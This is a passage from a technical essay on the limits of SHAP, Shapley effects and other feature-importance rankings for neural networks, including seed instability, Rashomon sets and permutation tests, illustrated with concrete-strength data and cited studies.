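Shapley effects apply the same formula to the variance of the output over all rows. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define the value of a subset as the share of variance that it explains:

$$v(S) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid \mathbf{x}_S]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

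This is a conditional version, because knowing one input also tells the analyst something about the inputs that depend on it.

Take $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.8x_3$, where every input is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and let $x_3$ be independent of both. The variance of $y$ is 4.44, of which 1.8 comes from the correlation.

| Share of variance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
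| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained alone | 81% | 81% | 14% |
| Explained when added last | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Shapley effect | 43% | 43% | 14% |

$x_3$ is the least important input by the first row and the most important by the second. The Shapley effects also put it last, and theirs is the only row that adds up to 100%.

However, $x_1$ contributes 81% if it joins before $x_2$ and 4% if it joins after, and never 43%. An engineer who removes the sensor for $x_1$ and keeps the other two would lose 4% of the explained variance, so the Shapley effect is the wrong number for that decision. Similarly, Iooss and Prieur point out that an analyst can't tell from Shapley effects which inputs to fix to bring the variance down to a target.

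Shapley effects avoid the reversal that correlation caused earlier in the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. With independent inputs, they divide the interaction equally between $x_2$ and $x_3$ and give 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 for the three inputs. When $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, the effects become 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44, so the ranking stays the same.

A Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total-effect indices when inputs are independent, but it may not when they are dependent. Iooss and Prieur derive formulas for $y = x_1 + x_2x_3$ with a correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, the Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 29%, while its first-order and total-effect indices are 24.5% and 25.5%.

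SHAP scores for a function can differ substantially from its Shapley effects, even when both rank the inputs in the same order. In the three-input example, marginal SHAP gives average absolute values of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.64. The SHAP score for $x_3$ is therefore 80% of the score for $x_1$, whereas its Shapley effect is only a third as large as that of $x_1$, because variance squares the differences.

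### An unused input with 40% of the credit

Now let $y = x_1$, and add an input $x_2$ that the function doesn't use but that has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Because of this correlation, $x_2$ alone explains 81% of the variance in $y$, but it explains nothing more once $x_1$ is included. Its Shapley effect is the average of 81% and 0%, or about 40%, and $x_1$ gets the other 60%.

The marginal version gives $x_2$ zero credit because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. For a single row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the marginal SHAP values are 1 and 0, and the conditional ones are 0.55 and 0.45.

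*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats marginal SHAP as a measure of how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to take another value, and conditional SHAP as a measure of how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the input. Marginal SHAP is therefore suited to finding out which inputs a network uses, and conditional SHAP to finding out which inputs carry information about its predictions.

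Marginal SHAP would give all the credit for specimen size to width in the network that used only width, give it all to length in the network that used only length, and divide it equally in the network that used both. Conditional SHAP would divide it equally in all three networks, because width and length can each be calculated exactly from the other.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They point out that the theory behind the SHAP software calls for conditional averages, but that parts of the software use marginal averages as an approximation. "SHAP values" in a paper may therefore refer to either version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal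 version evaluates the model at points where there are no data.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and argues that the games behind these methods don't match the purposes people use them for, except in narrow settings. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version is meaningful for the right purpose. They count the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data", and tested both on problems with different aims:

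- **Loans:** A model predicted which borrowers would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues set the highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster.
- **Genes:** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements, and fitted a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes.

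The gene result suggests that sharing credit can help when a model has picked one of several correlated inputs almost arbitrarily. But both tests used linear or logistic models, which extrapolate along straight lines, so the tests don't show how marginal SHAP behaves when a network has to predict for impossible mixes.

The conditional averages in the conditional version are hard to estimate. With 17 inputs, as in the fibre-reinforced concrete data, there are 131,072 subsets, and few of the 1,204 rows will match a given mix on even a handful of inputs. The analyst has to assume a distribution or fit another model, and errors in that model affect the ranking.

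### A SHAP value of 448

Marginal SHAP can produce implausibly large values, as it did on the Boston housing data. Borgonovo and colleagues computed SHAP values for house 63, which has a recorded value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars). The property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. Since the average house value is about 22.5, the other twelve inputs together must have received roughly −465 for the SHAP values to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average.

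The calculation combined tax rates with values of other inputs that don't occur with them, and some of the resulting predictions were as low as −1,000. These SHAP values satisfy all four axioms and divide the prediction exactly as the rule requires, but the subset values used in the rule are absurd.

The model was the same accurate linear regression with interactions that gave inflated shuffling scores. Its interaction terms multiply two inputs, so they can become very large when both inputs are unusual. Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect on their analysis of the neural network and the random forest for the same data, so the example doesn't show that a network would produce such values.

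### Recoding and duplicating inputs

SHAP values also depend on how the analyst encodes the inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a trained model fixed and changed only the encoding of age or race in the explanation. The model used decision trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, grouping age into 12 intervals moved it from first to fifth in the ranking. In some cases, age's rank changed by as many as 20 places.

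They attribute this to SHAP comparing a value with the others in its column. An age of 30 may be unusual in a data set even though "under 50" is typical. These rankings are for single predictions by classifiers, so the figure of 20 places doesn't carry over to a global ranking for concrete strength. The cause still applies, for example when one analyst records curing age in days and another records only "up to 28 days" or "over 28 days".

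Duplicate columns can change a global ranking too. Let $y = x_1 + 0.8x_3$ with independent inputs of unit variance. The Shapley effects are 61% for $x_1$ and 39% for $x_3$. Adding a second copy of $x_1$ to the table changes neither the function nor the information in the table, but each copy then gets 30.5%, and $x_3$ moves to first place.

An engineer can partly avoid this by adding up the SHAP values of related columns in each row before taking absolute values, as Hwang and colleagues do for the columns that encode race. The engineer still has to decide which columns to group.

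### What a SHAP value reveals about a small change

SHAP values are a poor guide to whether a little more of an ingredient would raise the predicted strength, which engineers often want to know. In the made-up network, cement has a SHAP value larger in magnitude than age for the young mix with little cement (−11.3 against −7.3). But the slope for cement is zero there, so adding a little cement would not change the predicted strength. The −11.3 reflects how the mix differs from the average one.

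*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the prediction minus the average. It is linear if, when a function is a sum of one curve per input, each input's value depends only on its own curve.

Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a prediction that rises with cement and one that falls. The user sees only the values from such a method. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as they do for reasonably large networks, then for any decision rule

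$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of being right when the second is true. Guessing by coin toss makes the two add up to exactly 1, and no rule can guarantee better results than that.

The proof constructs models that behave as required near the chosen row, then adjusts them far from that row to give the SHAP value any chosen value. A single input uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 illustrates the idea. At 0.5, the functions $x$, $1-x$ and the constant 0.5 all have a SHAP value of zero, although the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat.

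The theorem applies to regression, and it rules out inferring the direction of a small change from SHAP values alone unless further assumptions are made about the network. It does not apply to models known to be linear, where dividing a marginal SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean recovers the coefficient. It also doesn't cover conditional SHAP with dependent inputs, which isn't linear in this sense, as the credit for the unused $x_2$ shows. The theorem is about single rows, so it doesn't prove that a ranking by average absolute SHAP values is wrong.

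A worst-case result could be harmless in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight standard data sets of tables and images. For 20 test rows per data set, they moved one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the prediction changed. SHAP identified the direction that raised the prediction about as often as random guessing would, though slopes could do better on simple tables.

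Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's response directly. An engineer with a trained network can raise the cement in a given mix by 5, 10 and 20 kg and compare the predictions. This quickly shows how the network's predictions change with added cement, but not how the concrete itself would change.

### A deciding input with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticise SHAP. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that for some classifiers and rows, a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant inputs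 outrank relevant ones.

Those results left open whether regression models have the same problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that they can, even when the function is smooth. A version of their simplest example has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
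| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The average output is 0.75 when the analyst knows neither input, 1 when the analyst knows only $x_1$, and 1.25 when the analyst knows only $x_2$. So $x_1$ contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, and its SHAP value, the average of the two, is zero. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0.25. The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values here because the inputs are independent.

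So a SHAP value of zero does not prove that an input played no part in a regression model's prediction. The theorems show that an input that did play a part can have a value of zero, but not how often this happens in networks trained on engineering data. They also show little about global rankings. Over all four rows of the table, the average absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The total-effect indices, 0.56 and 0.89, give the same order, which is reasonable because $x_2$ causes the largest change in the table.

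One defence of SHAP is that logical relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that an influential early paper on Shapley explanations said any input with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. But the dummy axiom guarantees zero only for an input that never changes the value of any subset it joins, and here $x_2$ raises the average from 0.75 to 1.25 when it joins first. The theorems therefore refute a common way of reading SHAP values but do not contradict the axiom.

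The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) have since argued, in *The Explanation Game*, for keeping Shapley values but redefining SHAP scores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also blame SHAP's choice of $v$ and base their replacement on logic. For example, if $v$ is 1 for any subset that guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, $x_1$ gets all the credit in the last row. This definition addresses the critics' question, but a prediction of concrete strength rarely stays exactly constant, so for regression someone must also choose how large a change counts.

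Another defence is that marginal SHAP faithfully describes one model, which Chen and colleagues call being "true to the model". This is fair if "describes" means dividing the prediction among the inputs according to a stated rule. But the resulting ranking applies only to that network, and it may change when the engineer retrains the network with another seed.

### How a concrete study reads its SHAP ranking

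*Mechanical Strength Prediction of Steel-Polypropylene Fiber-Based High-Performance Concrete* (Chakma, Zhou and Chakma, 2025) uses SHAP to explain models of three kinds of strength. The data for compressive strength were 703 rows from published experiments. The best model combined two methods based on decision trees and reached an $R^2$ of 0.994 on test rows. SHAP ranked the polypropylene fibres' aspect ratio (length divided by diameter) first, followed by silica fume, steel fibre content and superplasticizer.

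They treat this ranking as a fact about concrete, writing that higher aspect ratios and more silica fume improve compressive strength. But the SHAP values show only that these inputs moved the model's predictions the most. They also don't explain how SHAP filled in absent inputs, so a reader can't tell whether the ranking is marginal or conditional.

The choice of input columns also affects how credit is divided. Cement, water and the water-binder ratio are all inputs, so the model can spread the effect of a wetter mix over several columns. The ratio's absence from the top four is therefore weak evidence that it matters less than the fibres. Specimen length and height contributed almost nothing, but length, height and width are correlated at about 0.99, so a model that uses width gains little from the other two.

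The fibre result has two further problems. A mix without polypropylene fibres has an aspect ratio of zero in the table, so the aspect ratio column also records whether a mix contains these fibres. In the one mix that Chakma and colleagues explain in detail, an aspect ratio of 400 lowers the predicted strength, but the highest aspect ratio in their summary of the data is 60.

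## Why do equally accurate networks rank the inputs differently?

Training a network again with another seed can reorder its inputs while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. This happens most easily when inputs are dependent, because one can then stand in for another. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The functions $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ then differ by a mean square of

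$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2x_1-2x_2)^2\right]=4\,(2-2\times0.99)=0.08$$

Each function has a variance of 4, so the difference is only 2% of the output variance. Yet the first function ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores $x_1$, so a method that measures which inputs a function uses will rank the inputs in opposite orders for the two functions.

Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a variance of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The measured output is $x_1+x_2+0.5x_3$ plus noise with a variance of 0.4. A network that computes $2x_1+0.5x_3$ and one that computes $2x_2+0.5x_3$ both have a mean squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for a perfect network. The corresponding $R^2$ values are 0.909 and 0.914. With 200 test rows, the measured error would typically vary by about 0.04 between test sets, so a difference of 0.02 gives an engineer little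 reason to reject either network.

### How the starting weights survive training

A linear equation $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$, with $x_3$ left out, is enough to show why training doesn't settle on one answer. Apart from the noise, its mean squared error is

$$0.995\,(a_1+a_2-2)^2+0.005\,(a_1-a_2)^2$$

The error rises steeply when the sum of the coefficients is wrong, but hardly at all when the coefficients are unequal. Training moves the coefficients in small steps down this slope, so it corrects their sum 199 times as fast as their difference. By the time it has removed 99% of the error in the sum, it has removed only about 2% of the difference.

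If the coefficients start at 0.3 and −0.3, they reach about 1.28 and 0.70, and swapping the starting values swaps the results. The starting values therefore determine the ranking, even though both equations have errors within about 0.002 of the lowest possible. With many more steps and enough data, both would reach the true values of 1 and 1. But engineers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, and a network's weights can change in many more ways than a linear equation's coefficients with almost no effect on the error.

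Training involves random choices besides the starting weights, including the order of the training rows and dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one of these three sources of randomness at a time. On three tabular data sets, the networks generally agreed least about which inputs were most important when the starting weights varied. These were classification tasks, so the result may not carry over exactly to predictions of a quantity such as strength.

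### The Rashomon set

In 2001 Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define it as all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ on the data is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest:

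$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\left\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}L(g)+\varepsilon\right\}$$

For the linear equations in the example, a tolerance of 0.02 restricts the sum $a_1+a_2$ to between 1.86 and 2.14 but allows the difference $a_1-a_2$ to be anything from −2 to 2. The set therefore ranges from $2x_1+0.5x_3$ to $2x_2+0.5x_3$.

Nobody can list all the near-optimal neural networks for a dataset. *VAR* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting near-optimal models, notes that complete lists are possible for decision trees and for models that add together one curve per input, but that researchers have only incomplete samples for neural networks. Fifty networks trained with different seeds are such a sample, and the networks it includes depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

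### Fifty networks and one passenger survey

De Oña and Garrido showed in 2014 how much the rankings of ordinary networks can vary. They used 858 surveys in which bus passengers around Granada scored 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained networks to predict the overall score from the other 12 scores. They tried every size from 1 to 30 hidden units and trained each size 50 times with different starting weights, which made 1,500 networks. Six hidden units gave the lowest average error, so the researchers compared the 50 networks of that size.

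With connection weights or partial derivatives, any of the 12 inputs could have an importance score anywhere from 0% to 100%. The profile and perturb methods gave steadier scores for some inputs. The frequency of the buses, for example, always scored above 70% with the profile method and above 55% with the perturb method.

They then averaged each input's importance over the 50 networks. The table shows the result for seven of the inputs, as percentages of the highest score:

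| Input | Profile | Perturb | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Proximity | 60 | 23 | 55 | 58 |
| Safety | 53 | 33 | 51 | 48 |
| Accessibility | 17 | 8 | 15 | 37 |
| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

Averaging made the four methods agree on the order of the inputs. All four put frequency, speed and information in the first three places, and the rank correlations between methods over all 12 inputs range from 0.90 to 0.98. The methods agree much less on how much importance each input has. For example, one method gives cleanliness 3% and another gives it 44%.

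This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four methods analysed the same 50 networks and a fault shared by those networks could affect every ranking. De Oña and Garrido don't report a second batch of 50, which would have tested whether the averages are reproducible. They say that earlier studies agree with their methods in ranking frequency, speed, punctuality and proximity highest. But in their own results, all four methods rank information third, and the perturb method ranks proximity only seventh.

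### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of input $j$ in model $f$. A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair.

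The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking of two such inputs, $j$ and $k$, is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one input above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it does so for every model. But one of the models gives $k$ more importance, so a faithful ranking would have to place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

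The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on whether its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry. Suppose that swapping $j$ and $k$ would leave the joint distribution of the inputs and output unchanged. Then, for any network that gives $j$ more importance, exchanging the weights leading from the two inputs produces a network that has the same expected error but gives $k$ more importance.

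The exchange works equally well for two independent inputs with equal effects, so zero correlation does not remove the problem, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to avoid it. Correlation makes the problem worse by letting inputs with unequal effects change places too.

They also describe the ranking of a collinear pair as a coin flip, with each order appearing half the time. Their derivation of the 50% figure assumes that each network gets new data as well as a new seed. Any single data table is slightly asymmetric, so networks trained on it with different seeds may put the same input first well over half the time.

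The theorem also applies however small the difference in importance is. The Shapley effects of $2x_1$ are about 51% for $x_1$ and 49% for $x_2$, and those of $2x_2$ are the reverse. The ranking flips, so the theorem applies, but an engineer would see almost no change in the percentages.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, using different random seeds, and ranked the inputs by SHAP. They counted a data set as unstable if it had at least one pair of inputs, with an absolute correlation above 0.5, that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

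A data set counts as unstable if even one pair of its inputs is unstable, so data sets with many inputs are more likely to be unstable. Of the 34 data sets with fewer than 20 inputs, 12 (35%) were unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 (93%) with 20 or more. The concrete data sets, with 8 and 17 inputs, are in the group with fewer than 20.

A closer study used breast tumour data with 30 inputs, which form 435 pairs. When each of 50 boosted-tree models had its own random split into training and test rows, 37% of the pairs were unstable. When all 50 models shared the same split, the figure fell to 23%. Caraker and colleagues attribute the drop to the test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows, which could explain part of it. Either way, 23% is the better estimate of the share of pairs that the seed alone makes unstable.

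Most of the paper's evidence comes from boosted trees, but it also includes 20 neural networks trained on the tumour data. Across these networks, 87% of the pairs of inputs were unstable. Two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 40%.

Computing SHAP values for a network involves random sampling, so Caraker and colleagues recomputed them 20 times for one fixed network. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable, or 4% with a larger sample, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. The comparison with the 37% for boosted trees is rough, because the number of models and the SHAP algorithm differed.

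The instability in the networks was not limited to near-duplicate inputs. According to the paper, 69% of the pairs in the tumour data lie within a correlated group. Even if all of these were unstable, unstable pairs between groups must have made up about 18% of all pairs.

Correlated inputs can also keep their order. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between two importances and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over retrained models, the chance that one model disagrees with the average order is roughly

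$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 31%, and a gap of two gives about 2%. In a set of loan data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.86 kept a stable order, because one contributed about three times as much as the other.

It is less clear how much two effects must differ before their ranking becomes stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

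### Averages and committees

The theorem does not rule out stable rankings that contain ties. In a simulation with four groups of five inputs and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, inputs from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models, while inputs from different groups changed order in less than 2%. A ranking that ties the inputs within each group and orders only the groups would therefore agree with nearly every model on the order of the groups.

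One early remedy was the network committee, which de Oña and Garrido credit to Cao and Qiao (2008). The engineer trains many networks, keeps the accurate ones and analyses them all. This can expose disagreements like the one among the 15 mining networks, where three different inputs ranked first, but the engineer still needs a rule for combining the rankings.

The simplest rule is to average the importances over seeds. Caraker and colleagues estimate that an average has a 5% chance of putting two inputs in the wrong order when the number of models is

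$$M\approx2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A gap of half a standard deviation requires averaging 11 models. The gap between the two measurements of cell size is only 0.15 standard deviations, which requires averaging about 120. In the boosted-tree experiment, the order of this pair flipped almost as often with averages of five models as with single models (44% against 45%), and it still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25. The paper reports a flip rate of zero for averages of 50, but it had only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average.

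Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the engineer also needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. The standard error shrinks as the number of networks grows, so two inputs that tie after 10 networks may not tie after 200.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show what can go wrong without such a rule. They trained five networks on 1,000 simulated rows, with a target function equivalent to

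$$-4\cos 2x_1-4\cos 2x_2+1.5x_3$$

and a fourth input that has no effect. They then explained one prediction at a point where all four inputs are equal, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ should get the same importance. The SHAP values of the averaged network were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. Averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ first, because four of the five networks did. The fifth network put $x_1$ first and had the second-lowest test error.

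### Ranges and partial orders

Instead of an average, an engineer can report the lowest and highest importance that an input has anywhere in the Rashomon set. This range is its model class reliance:

$$\left[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\varphi_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\varphi_j(f)\right]$$

For the linear equations fitted to $x_1+x_2+0.5x_3$ with a tolerance of 0.02, the ranges of permutation importance are:

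| Shuffled input | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 8.0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 8.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 7.4 | 8.5 |

The data provide a lot of information about how much a good equation relies on the pair, but very little about how much it relies on $x_1$.

A partial order ranks one input above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does. In this example, it ranks no single input above another. It does not even rank $x_1$ above $x_3$, because $x_1$ has no importance in the equation that uses $x_2$ instead. If the engineer treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group, every equation ranks the group above $x_3$. Averaging over many seeds would instead tie $x_1$ and $x_2$ and rank both above $x_3$.

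In the example with five networks, Laberge and colleagues conclude only that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each matter more than $x_3$. They leave out the fourth input because the networks disagree on whether its contribution is positive or negative. They also prove that any order their method states holds in the averaged rankings too, provided the tolerance is wide enough to include all the averaged models. The partial order therefore agrees with the average but can leave some pairs of inputs unranked.

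A wider tolerance admits more models, which leaves fewer statements on which they all agree. Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to house prices. They first removed strongly correlated inputs because they suspected these would make the disagreement worse. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage had a clearly negative effect on the price in the best-fitting model. Other models within the tolerance disagreed about the sign of this effect, so the partial order left garage area out.

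Their exact calculations cover additive models, random forests and one other kind of model, but not neural networks. An engineer using neural networks can only check whether the ones already trained agree. If 20% of all good networks would rank two inputs in the opposite order from the rest, five networks would all give the majority's order about a third of the time. With 20 networks, that chance falls to about 1%.

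Ranges can also change a lot when the data change slightly. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from a simulated table of 124 rows and listed the near-best models for each. The number of these models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, suggesting that a good model can do without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, suggesting that every good model relies on it.

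Their remedy, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the resamples. For each resampled table $b$, they find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ and the share of its models in which input $j$ has an importance of at most $k$. They then average these shares:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k)=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\left|\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b:\varphi_j(f)\le k\}\right|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right]$$

The result shows how often each level of importance occurs among good models, whereas a range shows only the lowest and highest levels. On four simulated problems, the method's intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time. The method needs a complete Rashomon set, however, so Donnelly and colleagues could apply it to decision trees and linear models but not to networks.

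To connect the distribution to the true function, they also assume that models with nearly the right error have nearly the right importances. This assumption is less plausible when inputs are near-duplicates. In the linear example, $a_1$ can be anything from 0 to 2 while the error stays within 0.02 of the minimum. Guaranteeing that $a_1$ is within 10% of its true value would require an error within 0.0002 of the minimum.

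A sample of good models may be enough in practice to approximate the ranking from a much larger set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 and 10,000 near-best trees using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. On a set of banking data, the ranking from the single best tree had a $\tau$ of −0.22 with the ranking from all 10,000, while the ranking from the best 100 had a $\tau$ of 0.64. However, these were the best trees from an exhaustive search, and an engineer has only the networks that training happens to produce.

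### Can a stable average be wrong?

Averaging over enough seeds gives a reproducible result, but that result reflects what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose the output depends on $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. Suppose also that we train many linear equations from random starting coefficients that average zero, and stop when 99% of the error in the sum of the two coefficients is gone. The average coefficients will be about 0.51 for $x_1$ and 0.48 for $x_2$. Averaging over a million seeds would make these estimates very precise, but it would not remove the near-tie.

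The ranking can also depend on whether the engineer averages the networks' importances or their predictions, even when both averages are stable. Suppose the output is $x_1+x_2+1.2x_3$, and half the networks compute $2x_1+1.2x_3$ while the other half compute $2x_2+1.2x_3$. The average permutation importances are 3.98 for $x_1$, 3.98 for $x_2$ and 2.88 for $x_3$, so $x_3$ ranks last. Averaging the predictions first gives exactly the true function, whose importances are 2, 2 and 2.88, so $x_3$ ranks first.

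Averaging also does not remove the inflation that extrapolation causes in permutation importance. The inflation remained in the ranks that Hooker and Mentch averaged over 50 repetitions.

Changing the seed also would not reveal how much the ranking depends on faults in the data. For example, every network trained on the full fibre-reinforced concrete table is fitted to the same suspect superplasticizer value. Resampling the rows might reveal that value's effect, because a random resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, leaves out any given row about 37% of the time.

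## Which claims about importance can be tested statistically?

Averaging an input's importance score over many networks makes the score more reproducible, but it doesn't show whether the input has any effect. Even an input with no effect gets some importance, because chance patterns in a finite table pull its weights away from zero. A statistical test starts from a claim called the null hypothesis, for example that an input has nothing to do with strength. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against that null hypothesis only, so the engineer has to know which one the test uses.

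### Shuffling the output

The best-known test for neural networks is the randomisation test that Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, proposed for connection weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, use a variation with these steps:

1. Train a network on the real data and record the connection weight $C_j$ of each input.
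2. Shuffle the measured outputs among the rows and leave the inputs where they are.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its connection weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Call an input significant if its real weight is larger than 95% of its weights from the shuffled data.

With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ |C_j^{(b)}|\ge|C_j|\}}{B+1}$$

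(Kingston and colleagues don't mention absolute values, but without them the rule would never select an input with a negative weight, and two of the three inputs they select have one.)

Shuffling the output breaks its relation to every input at once. The null hypothesis is therefore that the output is unrelated to all the inputs taken together:

$$H_0:\ y\perp(x_1,\dots,x_p)$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". A small p-value for cement means that cement's weight would be unusual if nothing in the table had anything to do with strength. An engineer whose network predicts well already knows that this is false.

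Rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that cement itself matters. In the earlier example, the output depends on $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. Training that stops early gave $x_2$ an average coefficient of 0.48, and a coefficient in a linear equation corresponds to a connection weight in a network. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows and the starting coefficients are typically about 0.1 in size. With shuffled outputs, the same training gives $x_2$ coefficients of about 0.07 in size. The test would therefore find $x_2$ highly significant, although it provides no information about the output beyond what $x_1$ provides.

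Kingston and colleagues tried their version on a simulated series with a known formula:

$$x_t=0.3x_{t-1}-0.6x_{t-4}-0.5x_{t-9}+\text{noise}$$

Their network had the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. They removed whatever was not significant, retrained the network and tested again. Only the three correct inputs were left after four rounds with one training algorithm and after seven with another. But after the first round, when the network still had all 15 inputs, its largest connection weights, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to $x_{t-12}$ and $x_{t-13}$, which don't appear in the formula. A ranking taken at that stage would have been badly wrong, even though the network's error was 0.542, slightly lower than the final network's 0.544. Because the tests were repeated, the 95% level also no longer describes the procedure as a whole.

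Ewald and colleagues describe a method called PIMP that also shuffles the output and retrains, but compares permutation importances instead of weights. It tests the same null hypothesis.

### Three hypotheses that people confuse

Engineers usually care about one of three more specific null hypotheses:

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | What rejecting it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input is unrelated to the output | $x_j\perp y$ | The input is informative on its own |
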